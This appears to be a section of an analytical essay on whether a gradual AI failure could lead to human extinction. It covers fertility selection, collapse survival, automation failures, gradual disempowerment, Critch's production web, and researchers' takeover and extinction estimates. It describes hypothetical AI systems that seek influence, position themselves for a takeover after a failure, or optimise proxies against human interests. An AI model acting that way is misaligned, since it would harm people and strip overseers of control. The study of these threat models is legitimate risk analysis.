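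In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) assumed a heritability of 0.3, meaning that genes account for 30% of the variation in fertility between people. This is in the middle of the range found by studies of twins and families in modern populations. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, in which the average child always comes from a family one child larger than the average woman has. Fertility then rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 births per woman every generation. A country at 1.0 births per woman would return to replacement in under four generations.

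This change to the UN's method raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and projected population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

The model predicts that fertility will rise steadily once a country has finished its long decline, but so far this hasn't happened. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) reports that many countries already below replacement a decade ago have since fallen further. Selection may well be raising births while cultural change lowers them by more. One of the two researchers, replying to an Overcoming Bias post about their work, *How Long Will Population Fall?*, agreed that it was fair to ask whether fertility would return above replacement, and called for more research on how culture and heritability interact.

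Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, included culture in their model: people get their preferences from their parents but copy their way of life from others around them. When a lifestyle with few children first appears, it spreads quickly among those already inclined to prefer it, and births fall. The people who still want large families then become more numerous with each generation, and births recover. The decline lasts only if people keep inventing new lifestyles with few children, each attracting some of those who resisted the earlier ones.

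### Do the children stay?

All of this depends on children growing up to behave like their parents. Suppose 0.1% of humanity, or 8.2 million people, belong to a group with 3 births per woman. If every child stays in the group, it grows by 3 / 2.1 = 1.43 times per generation, or about 35-fold in ten generations (300 years). If everyone else has 1.0 births per woman, they shrink from 8.2 billion to about 5 million over the same period, and the group would then make up 98% of humanity.

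If some of the children leave and live like everyone else, the growth rate has to be multiplied by the share who stay:

| Share of children who stay | Growth per generation | Size of the group after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.43 | 290 million |
| 90% | 1.29 | 101 million |
| 80% | 1.14 | 31 million |
| 70% | 1.00 | 8.2 million |
| 60% | 0.86 | 1.8 million |
| 50% | 0.71 | 280,000 |

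A group whose women have far more children than replacement requires can still shrink if too few of those children stay in it, which is the central point of *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022). The share that must stay is 2.1 divided by the number of births per woman, so a group with 3 births per woman shrinks if it keeps less than 70% of its children. A group with 6 births can lose almost two-thirds of its children and hold steady, while one with 2.5 can lose only 16%.

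Outsiders can also join the high-fertility group, which helps, but not always enough to prevent population decline. In one example by Arenberg and colleagues, women in the high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters and other women have 0.33. The population still declines even though 80 percent of the high-fertility group's children stay in it and a quarter of the other group's children join.

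However, once the mix of the two groups in that example has settled, the total population falls by only about 1.3% per generation. At that rate, 8.2 billion people would take around 30,000 years to fall to 10,000. Arenberg and colleagues set out only to prove that selection doesn't guarantee growth, and they do, but their example also shows that selection can delay extinction for a very long time without restoring growth.

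Their evidence about real groups is a bigger problem for the selection argument. In surveys from 48 mostly developing countries with almost 45% of the world's people, they found family sizes falling in all but two countries. In India they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and births fell in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. So groups with many children are having fewer, and some of those children are leaving the group.

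Selection already has at least some effect. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate that differences between families raise the next generation's fertility by about 4% in populations with fewer than three births per woman, which would lift a rate of 1.5 to only 1.56. They also cite a study in which a small group with very high fertility would take about seven centuries to change the world's population much, and they mention this as a reason not to count on such groups. But at 1.5 births per woman, humanity would still have more than a million people after seven centuries, so the group's growth would come soon enough to prevent extinction. At 1.0 births, it would come too late unless the group had kept its own numbers up in the meantime.

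For low birth rates to end the species, then, every group that has many children must either start having fewer or see its children leave, and no new group with many children can replace it. This is much harder to bring about than a fall in the average birth rate.

### What AI would change

A persuasive AI system makes selection less reliable because it can reach groups that are now fairly separate. Suppose there are 1,000 communities with large families, and each has only a 1% chance of resisting whatever is reducing births elsewhere. If their chances are independent, the probability that none resists is about 1 in 23,000. But the chances aren't independent if all the communities use the same few AI systems, because whatever persuades the young people in one may well work in the others.

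In the model by Kolk and colleagues, a lasting decline requires a continuing supply of new lifestyles. AI systems could also provide that supply. Human culture may produce one large change in lifestyle per generation. A system that tries out entertainments and companions on billions of users can produce a new one whenever the old one loses its effect, and can target the people who resisted before. This could happen without anyone wanting fewer births. A measure of satisfaction counts a contented childless person as a success and does not fall because a child was never born. As already described, some measures even reward a system for preventing births.

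There are good reasons to doubt that AI persuasion would reach everyone. Winning an argument or a donation in one chat, as the AI did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, is very different from changing how many children someone has over 20 years. Communities such as the Amish already limit the technology they use, partly to keep their children in the community, and they would be among the last to adopt chatbots. An AI system could reach them only if they let it in or it forced its way in. A system trying to satisfy people who want large families would also presumably help them have more children, through cheaper housing, better medicine and overnight childcare. But Gietel-Basten and colleagues note that people in some sizeable populations say they want about one child, so getting what they want wouldn't bring those populations back to replacement.

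Longer lives would slow the decline or nearly stop it. If medicine ended death from ageing and disease, and accidents killed 1 in 1,000 people each year, a population of 8.2 billion with no births would take about 13,600 years to fall to 10,000. Smaller gains would do little. Spears and colleagues found that raising life expectancy to 120 instead of 100 hardly changed their results, because the extra years come after people have finished having children.

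Machines could also take over some of the work of having children. Geruso and Spears mention artificial wombs and synthetic nannies, but doubt that anyone should rely on them, because the number of scientists would fall as the population shrinks. That objection is weaker in the whimper scenario, where AI systems do most of the research and their number doesn't fall with the population. With such machines, a population could survive even if very few people wanted to be parents. If one woman in ten had all the children, each would need to have about 21 to keep the population steady. That is not feasible with ordinary pregnancies and a single household, but it might be with artificial wombs and unlimited help.

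A system that maximizes total satisfaction would have a strong reason to build all this, but one that maximizes average satisfaction would not, unless the people already alive were unhappy about the lack of children. Someone would still have to decide that the children should exist, and in a world run on satisfaction surveys, only people already born could answer.

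## Could a dependent humanity survive a loss of support or competition for resources?

Even if people keep having children, those children need food. In the whimper scenario, AI systems would probably grow most of the food, run the power grid and deliver the medicine. People could die out if that support stopped, or if the systems kept working but used so much land, water and energy that too little was left for people.

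### How many people could live without industry?

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* examines whether the survivors of a global catastrophe would die out within about a generation. She considers disasters that kill 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people, followed by the failure of nearly all industrial farming, water supply, power and transport.

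Without industry, the Earth can feed far fewer people. Rodriguez cites estimates that it could feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers with extremely simple tools, or perhaps 3 billion settled farmers who eat little meat and farm very well. If today's 8.2 billion people lost industry for good, at least 5 billion would therefore die, and possibly more than 8 billion. But even 10 million survivors would be ten thousand times the 1,000 people at the top of her range for a minimum viable population.

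The survivors would have some time to adapt. Rodriguez estimates that existing food and supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. She expects people to fight over them, and thinks the smaller population left afterwards could live on what remained for up to a decade while learning to farm, fish or hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers and wouldn't need to learn.

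Survivors might not learn the skills they need in time. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died slowly after becoming stranded in the Arctic, because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several such expeditions had lacked, and found almost all of it or a close substitute. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since reading about seal hunting is much easier than doing it while starving. But survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic bottles, and only some of their attempts would need to succeed.

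Her best argument is about the number of separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others' fates, which Rodriguez considers somewhat reasonable because a drought or a polluted river affects only some groups. If there were also a 5% chance of something that kills every group at once, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

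Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls her estimates of supplies very rough, and she doesn't account for a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, similarly commented under Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out.

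The video also points out that survivors might struggle to rebuild industry if people had already burned the easily reached coal. That would be a reason to expect a poor future, but not necessarily extinction, since people lived without industry for most of their history.

A failure of AI-run farming could kill more people than all the wars in history and still leave the species very far from extinction. The main reason to doubt that humanity would survive is that people in the whimper scenario might be much less prepared than people today. Machines might have replaced the subsistence farmers, warehouses might hold only a few days' food, and the survival handbooks might exist only on servers that have lost power. Humanity's survival would then depend on whichever groups still fed themselves. If 0.1% of people did so, there would be 8.2 million of them, as many as in Rodriguez's example.

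### How do people lose practical knowledge?

The experiments on deskilling lasted months at most, but archaeological evidence covers thousands of years. The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that its people then lost many useful skills.

The clearest evidence concerns bone tools. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians also seem to have stopped catching fish, although one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones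 at an early site came from the stomachs of seals.

Henrich explains the losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment. In a large population, somebody is likely to improve on the original, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small population, the best copy may be worse than the original, so the skill declines a little each time.

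Let N be the number of people who learn from one another, α how far the most common copy falls short of the original, and β how much the copies vary. With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich uses, known as a Gumbel distribution, the average skill changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.58) − α

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The number of learners needed to maintain a skill therefore rises very steeply with its difficulty, as these invented values show:

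| How hard the skill is to copy (α/β) | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 80 |
| 8 | About 1,700 |
| 12 | About 91,000 |

A population of a few thousand would keep the first two skills and lose the third. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which some simple stone tools improved while more complicated equipment disappeared.

Critics doubt that population size matters this much. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that Henrich's model relies on strong assumptions about how skills are distributed and learned. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that everyone in the model can learn from everyone else. When Baldini divided the population into groups and gave people realistically small social networks, total population size had little effect in most cases. The number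 of people each learner could observe and the rate of copying errors mattered more.

Baldini's version is more worrying for a society run by machines. If AI systems do all the farming, a child may have nobody to copy even in a population of billions, so the kind of loss that took thousands of years in Tasmania could be complete once the last farmers die. But a good manual or video reduces copying errors. In the example above, reducing α/β from 12 to 8 cuts the number of learners needed from about 91,000 to 1,700. Records could therefore preserve much knowledge, provided that people can read them without the machines and have time to practise.

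People can also live with much less knowledge than they have now. Tasmanians survived in a cool climate with very few kinds of tool for about ten thousand years after the sea isolated them. But they had learned to use those tools from childhood, and people who had always relied on AI would not have.

### What if the machines fail together?

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time. He expects it to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly, which creates conditions that others weren't trained for. Those systems then fail too, and people panic and make things worse.

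Systems that seek influence have another reason to fail together. Once people could no longer recover from a failure, these systems would gain more by securing a strong position for the aftermath than by continuing to behave well.

This failure is part of the "bang" scenario, but ordinary systems that only pursue a proxy could also fail in unfamiliar conditions. If the same few AI models managed farms, ports and power stations everywhere, one bad response could spread around the world even if no system sought power. Christiano thinks people could protect themselves only through a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. If people kept fixing small failures, they might never see the medium-sized failure that would convince them the expense was justified.

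The survivors in Rodriguez's argument can use unattended shops and unguarded farmland. If the AI systems simply break, people in the whimper scenario might have similar access, and her argument would mostly apply. But Christiano thinks powerful influence-seeking systems would remain after the failure he describes. If those systems kept people away from the food stores and the land, people would not have a decade to learn farming.

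A deliberate withdrawal of support is less likely, since a system that optimizes human welfare usually has a reason to feed people and would try to restart the farms. It couldn't do so if it had stopped working or no longer controlled the resources that farming needs.

### Why might society stop serving people?

Competition for those resources could threaten people even if nothing breaks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI system planning it.

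They start by asking why economies and governments serve people. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, which they think is easier to overlook, is that economies and governments have always needed people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee for people because people can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working.

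AI could end companies' and governments' need for people. If machines do the work, most income no longer goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. If its police and soldiers are also automated, it no longer has to worry that they will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

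Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after the people who believed it had died or become powerless.

Companies and countries that keep people in charge would then lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another would only move the problem. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

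Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. Cognitive work would be cheap, so entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods could be plentiful while food was not. A survey that measured only mood might not detect the problem for a while.

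Kulveit and colleagues conclude from this that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because the loss of power would be worldwide and permanent, and because human flourishing takes substantial resources.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Surviving takes far less than flourishing, and a government that doesn't need its citizens won't necessarily starve them. Several oil states give their citizens a comfortable life and very little power. The paper's strongest point is that regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed in the past because they depended on human labour, whereas an automated regime could let its people starve and keep running. Automation therefore removes a limit on how badly things can go, but extinction would still require something to cut off people's food.

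### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humanity might lose this support. In his story, software helps managers make profitable decisions and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and power begin trading mainly with one another, and robots replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Eventually, these firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

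For a long time people do very well, because the web sells them a huge range of goods at very low prices. These benefits also make the web hard to stop. In Critch's story, courts judge whether a company harms competition by whether it leaves consumers worse off, and these companies don't. This test is another proxy for welfare that looks good while people lose control. The companies also switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer follow their activities.

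By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, none of which the machines need, until nobody can live.

Critch retells the story twice, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate to keep up. In the version with banks, countries with loose rules grow rich, stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance, and shutting the web down would mean a civil war with the people who depend on it for their living. Every version ends the same way, which Critch uses to argue that competition drives the process, so fixing one company or one AI system wouldn't prevent it.

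But retelling a story with the same ending doesn't make the ending more likely. Critch assumes that the firms' real goals are opaque results of training that nobody chose. If the firms instead did what their human shareholders wanted, they could be just as automated and efficient. The shareholders might treat other people badly, but they would have a strong reason to keep the air breathable. The production web scenario therefore depends on a failure of alignment or human ownership, as well as on competition.

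### Do welfare measures prevent crowding out?

A system that maximizes the total satisfaction of living people would keep enough farmland to feed them. That protection lasts only while such systems control society's resources, and they might lose control to faster-growing systems that ignore people.

Suppose 99% of the economy supports people and grows by 8% a year, while the remaining 1% spends nothing on them and grows by 10%. After about 250 years, the two parts are the same size, and after 500 years the second part makes up 99% of the economy. This alone doesn't hurt anybody, because the part that supports people has also grown enormously.

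The danger comes from competition for resources in fixed supply, such as the Earth's surface and the sunlight that falls on it. If the indifferent systems need more of these, they have to buy or take them from someone. The same distinction between a smaller share and smaller holdings applied to Bostrom's hobbyists, who survived if property rights held.

A slower-growing group can also use its early advantage. For most of those 250 years, the systems that look after people would control most of the economy, and could ban or tax the ones that don't. Competition between countries makes this harder, since each would fall behind if it acted alone. Restricting those systems would be easier if looking after people took only a tiny share of an economy's resources, because the difference in growth rates would then be much smaller than in this example.

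### Could people simply buy what they need?

In a very rich economy, even a tiny share of the income might be enough to live on. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and a person needs $1,000 a year to survive. Feeding and housing 8.2 billion people then takes 8.2% of everything produced. If AI makes the economy 100 times larger, the share they need depends on what happens to the price of necessities:

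| Price of necessities compared with today | Share of output that people need |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.08% |
| 10 times higher | 0.8% |
| 100 times higher | 8.2% |
| 1,000 times higher | 82% |

People could survive with almost no share in the economy if AI makes food and housing cheaper, but economic growth doesn't help them if the prices of necessities rise just as fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that competition from AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property. Land is the most likely cause of rising prices, because nobody can make much more of it. But better technology can also let people grow more food on less land, so prices could rise or fall.

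People who own what they need are safer than people who have to buy it. If the price of farmland rises a hundredfold, a tenant may starve, but a family that farms its own land can go on eating. Rising prices can still force the family out indirectly, for example through property taxes. At a 1% tax rate, a family with a farm worth $100,000 owes $1,000 a year. If demand from AI companies raises the land's value to $10 million, the tax rises to $100,000, and the family probably has to sell. The sale would make the family rich, but it would then have to buy food grown on other people's land, which could use up the money.

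People could also own shares in the AI companies. If humans own most of the capital when machines take over the work, they can live on profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues reply, citing Beren Millidge, that England's landowning aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital therefore doesn't guarantee lasting power, but the aristocrats didn't starve. A worse problem is that many people own almost nothing today, so they would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

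State transfers could feed a dependent humanity. Governments already support many people who don't work, such as pensioners, and supporting them would take a smaller share of a richer economy. Kulveit and colleagues are right that people who depend on the state would have little leverage if it stopped paying. However, a government doesn't need a strong incentive to continue something that takes almost none of its resources, especially if humans still hold office.

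Each of these protections requires someone to enforce the rules. AI systems might respect human property because they rely on the same laws to deal with one another. But societies have often protected some groups' property while taking it from others, as the British did when they confiscated Māori land. Ownership is also worth little if the owner's orders have no effect, as in Christiano's picture of people who are rich only on paper.

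Humanity would go extinct only if every group lost access to food, including those that support themselves. A community that farms by hand would be barely affected if the AI systems broke down, which makes it humanity's best protection against a sudden failure. It would be much less protected against machines that keep expanding, because they might compete for its land. Rodriguez's groups were safe partly because a drought in one place doesn't cause a drought everywhere. But a worldwide demand for land and energy would reach all of them, and skill at farming wouldn't help them keep their fields.

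## How likely do researchers think extinction is, compared with survival without control?

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt are among the few researchers who estimate the risks of losing control and of dying separately. Christiano's estimates imply that most people would die in about half of AI takeovers, and Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover ends in extinction at about 25%. Both estimates cover takeovers in general, so they don't apply directly to the "whimper" scenario. The largest surveys are even less useful here because their main question combines extinction with loss of control.

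### Why the big surveys can't settle it

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asks AI researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question combines the two outcomes, a researcher who answers 10% could be thinking mainly of everybody dying or mainly of people living comfortably under machines forever.

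*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers' median answer in 2023 was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The audience of an event at Harvard answered a similar question for the same paper, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The results depend heavily on who answers, since people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

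AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio warns against reading these figures as probabilities of extinction and reports no separate figure for extinction.

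We can't easily guess how the researchers would have divided their answers, because small changes in wording can have large effects. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

In the same survey, 77% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion in the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. So more of them worry about one part of the whimper scenario than about the usual takeover scenario, but a person can worry about manipulation without thinking that it will kill anyone.

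*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers have the same ambiguity as the human answers. They also aren't independent evidence, since language models learn largely from what people have written.

Some estimates cover extinction alone. A forecasting tournament produced an estimate near 3% for extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects much higher personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

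These figures refer to different periods and conditions, so averaging them makes little sense. They also don't include each person's estimate of the chance that people survive but permanently lose control. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance might give that outcome 3% too, or might give it 30% and so think that people would usually survive losing control.

### A survey that named the whimper

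In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent 135 researchers in AI safety and governance a survey, published in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. One of the five was the whimper scenario, listed as Part 1 of *What failure looks like*.

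The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. The "other" option had a median of 20%. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe from AI had happened, so these figures are much larger than the overall chance of each scenario. Someone who thought such a catastrophe was 10% likely, and that the whimper scenario had a 15% chance of being the cause, would put the overall chance of that scenario at 1.5%.

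Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey described the whimper as AI systems pursuing easily measured goals, "causing us to permanently lose some influence over the future". This description doesn't mention extinction, so a respondent who expected the whimper to kill everyone could have given the same answers as one who expected it to kill nobody. For Part 2, the "bang", the question covered people becoming extinct *or* permanently losing all influence, which combines the two outcomes as AI Impacts does.

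The definition of a catastrophe due to AI also caused some confusion. It included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A nuclear war would count if a well-aligned AI would have prevented it, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases.

### Christiano's numbers

In 2023 Christiano published personal estimates, partly because people had misunderstood figures he gave on a podcast. He wanted to distinguish the chance of humans dying from the chance of a bad future.

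| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any of these ways | 46% |

The deaths in the table occur within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The last row adds the 22%, the 9% and the 15%, but not the 11%, which is already included in the 22% for takeovers. Futures in which most people die make up 20 of the 46 percentage points, so in more than half of Christiano's ruined futures, by probability, most people are still alive after ten years.

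The whimper probably counts as a takeover under his definition, which covers any outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He adds that such a world might not be terrible. The 22% also includes violent seizures of power, which presumably kill more people than a whimper would, so half may be too high for the whimper alone.

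Christiano's numbers also don't measure extinction. By "most" he means more than half of humanity, and a disaster that killed 60% of today's population would leave over three billion people. But a population dwindling because of low birth rates would still look healthy after ten years.

He thinks the world is fairly robust against extinction but much less robust against takeovers and other failures, where nothing outside the system forces a correction. He warned readers not to rely on his figures, saying they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

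In reply, another researcher put the probability of takeover at 24% and guessed that many people would live reasonably well in about half of the takeovers he was imagining. This was close to Christiano's view, but he took the similarity mostly as a sign that such numbers contain little information.

Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but the quotation is about control. It suggests that he finds an early takeover more likely than he used to, but doesn't indicate how many people he thinks would survive it.

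### Greenblatt's numbers

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. He first asks whether people would die as a by-product of the AIs' industrial growth. He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 80% likely that a slight motive would be enough. That gives people a 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance of being spared.

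He raises this to about 75%, mainly because some AI systems might care about people much more than slightly. In the other 25% of cases, industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, and in 15% of all cases it kills everyone. He then adds about 4 percentage points for AI systems that actively want to kill or transform people and about 5 for killing during the takeover, which brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25%.

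In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about half.

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his first guess, an 85% chance that an AI would care even slightly. A reader who replied to him couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. With 15%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

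Greenblatt's definitions also fit the whimper scenario poorly. He doesn't count it as a takeover if the AI systems got their power by paying or trading with people and mostly kept their side of the deal. Some versions of the whimper might not be takeovers by his definition, because people hand over power willingly and get real benefits at first.

His time limit matters even more, because he counts an extinction only if everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover. At 1.0 births per woman, more than a million people would still be alive by then. So his 25% leaves out most of the slow decline through falling births, although it does include worlds where people are alive with rewired brains.

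### Extinction as a separate endpoint

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not estimate any probabilities, but it distinguishes three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment. The first two closely match categories in Ord's classification. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over where civilization is going and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they stay alive and prosperous.

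Some researchers describe disempowerment as a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose their agency, and then lose the means of restoring it. This sequence ends in permanent disempowerment. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow also has to explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive and adapt.

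Experiments on flattery and deskilling are evidence about whether people lose agency, and the colonization of New Zealand is evidence about whether they can regain it. Even perfect evidence on both questions would not support the further claim that humans go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that is already extinct, because technology might still affect whether the first leads to the second. Artificial wombs are one example of such technology.

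Their mathematical notation adds much less. They write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) is society's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. If capability grows faster than control, the difference between them increases, as it would for any two quantities.

The equation is informative about the world only if both terms are measured in the same unit. If capability is the hours of work an AI can complete and control is the number of trained inspectors, the difference between them is meaningless. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that no agreed measure exists and call the gap conceptual. They also note that a widening gap can still be safe if the safeguards began with a large safety margin.

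### How much depends on the last step?

They warn against multiplying factors such as capability and autonomy into one formula for every kind of AI risk, because different disasters work differently. For a single route, though, multiplication is fine as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For the whimper, the calculation is:

chance of extinction = chance that the proxies fail badly × chance of lock-in if they fail × chance that everyone dies if there is lock-in

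Suppose there is a 40% chance that the proxies fail badly, and a 25% chance that people then get locked in. These inputs are only illustrative. Together they give a 10% chance of lock-in, and the last step determines how that 10% divides:

| Chance that everyone dies after lock-in | Extinction | Survival without control | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
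| 50% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Three people could give AI Impacts the same answer of 10% for extinction and survival without control combined, even if their estimates for extinction alone differ by up to tenfold. One might consider extinction a remote possibility, while another considers it as likely as survival without control.

Part of that disagreement could come from considering different lengths of time. Suppose a locked-in humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each century. The chance that it has died out is 0.1% after ten years, the period in Christiano's estimates, and 3% after 300 years, Greenblatt's limit. It reaches 5% after about 500 years and 50% after about 7,000. Because "permanent" lock-in has no end date, two people who agree on the risk per century could still choose opposite ends of the table. The risk could also be highest during the first few years, when people might still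 fight back, and then fall to almost nothing if the machines protect whoever is left.

The last step also combines several ways of dying out. Suppose that, after lock-in, there is a 5% chance that AI systems remove people, 1% that everyone dies of self-neglect, 5% that births fall too low for too long, and 10% that people lose the food or land they need. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

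1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 20%

The four possibilities probably aren't independent. An AI that cares even slightly about people would make all of them less likely, while an indifferent one would make most of them more likely. The 20% could then be an average of two very different risks. If half of the possible AI systems posed a 2% risk of extinction and the other half posed a 38% risk, the average would be 20%, although no system would pose a 20% risk.
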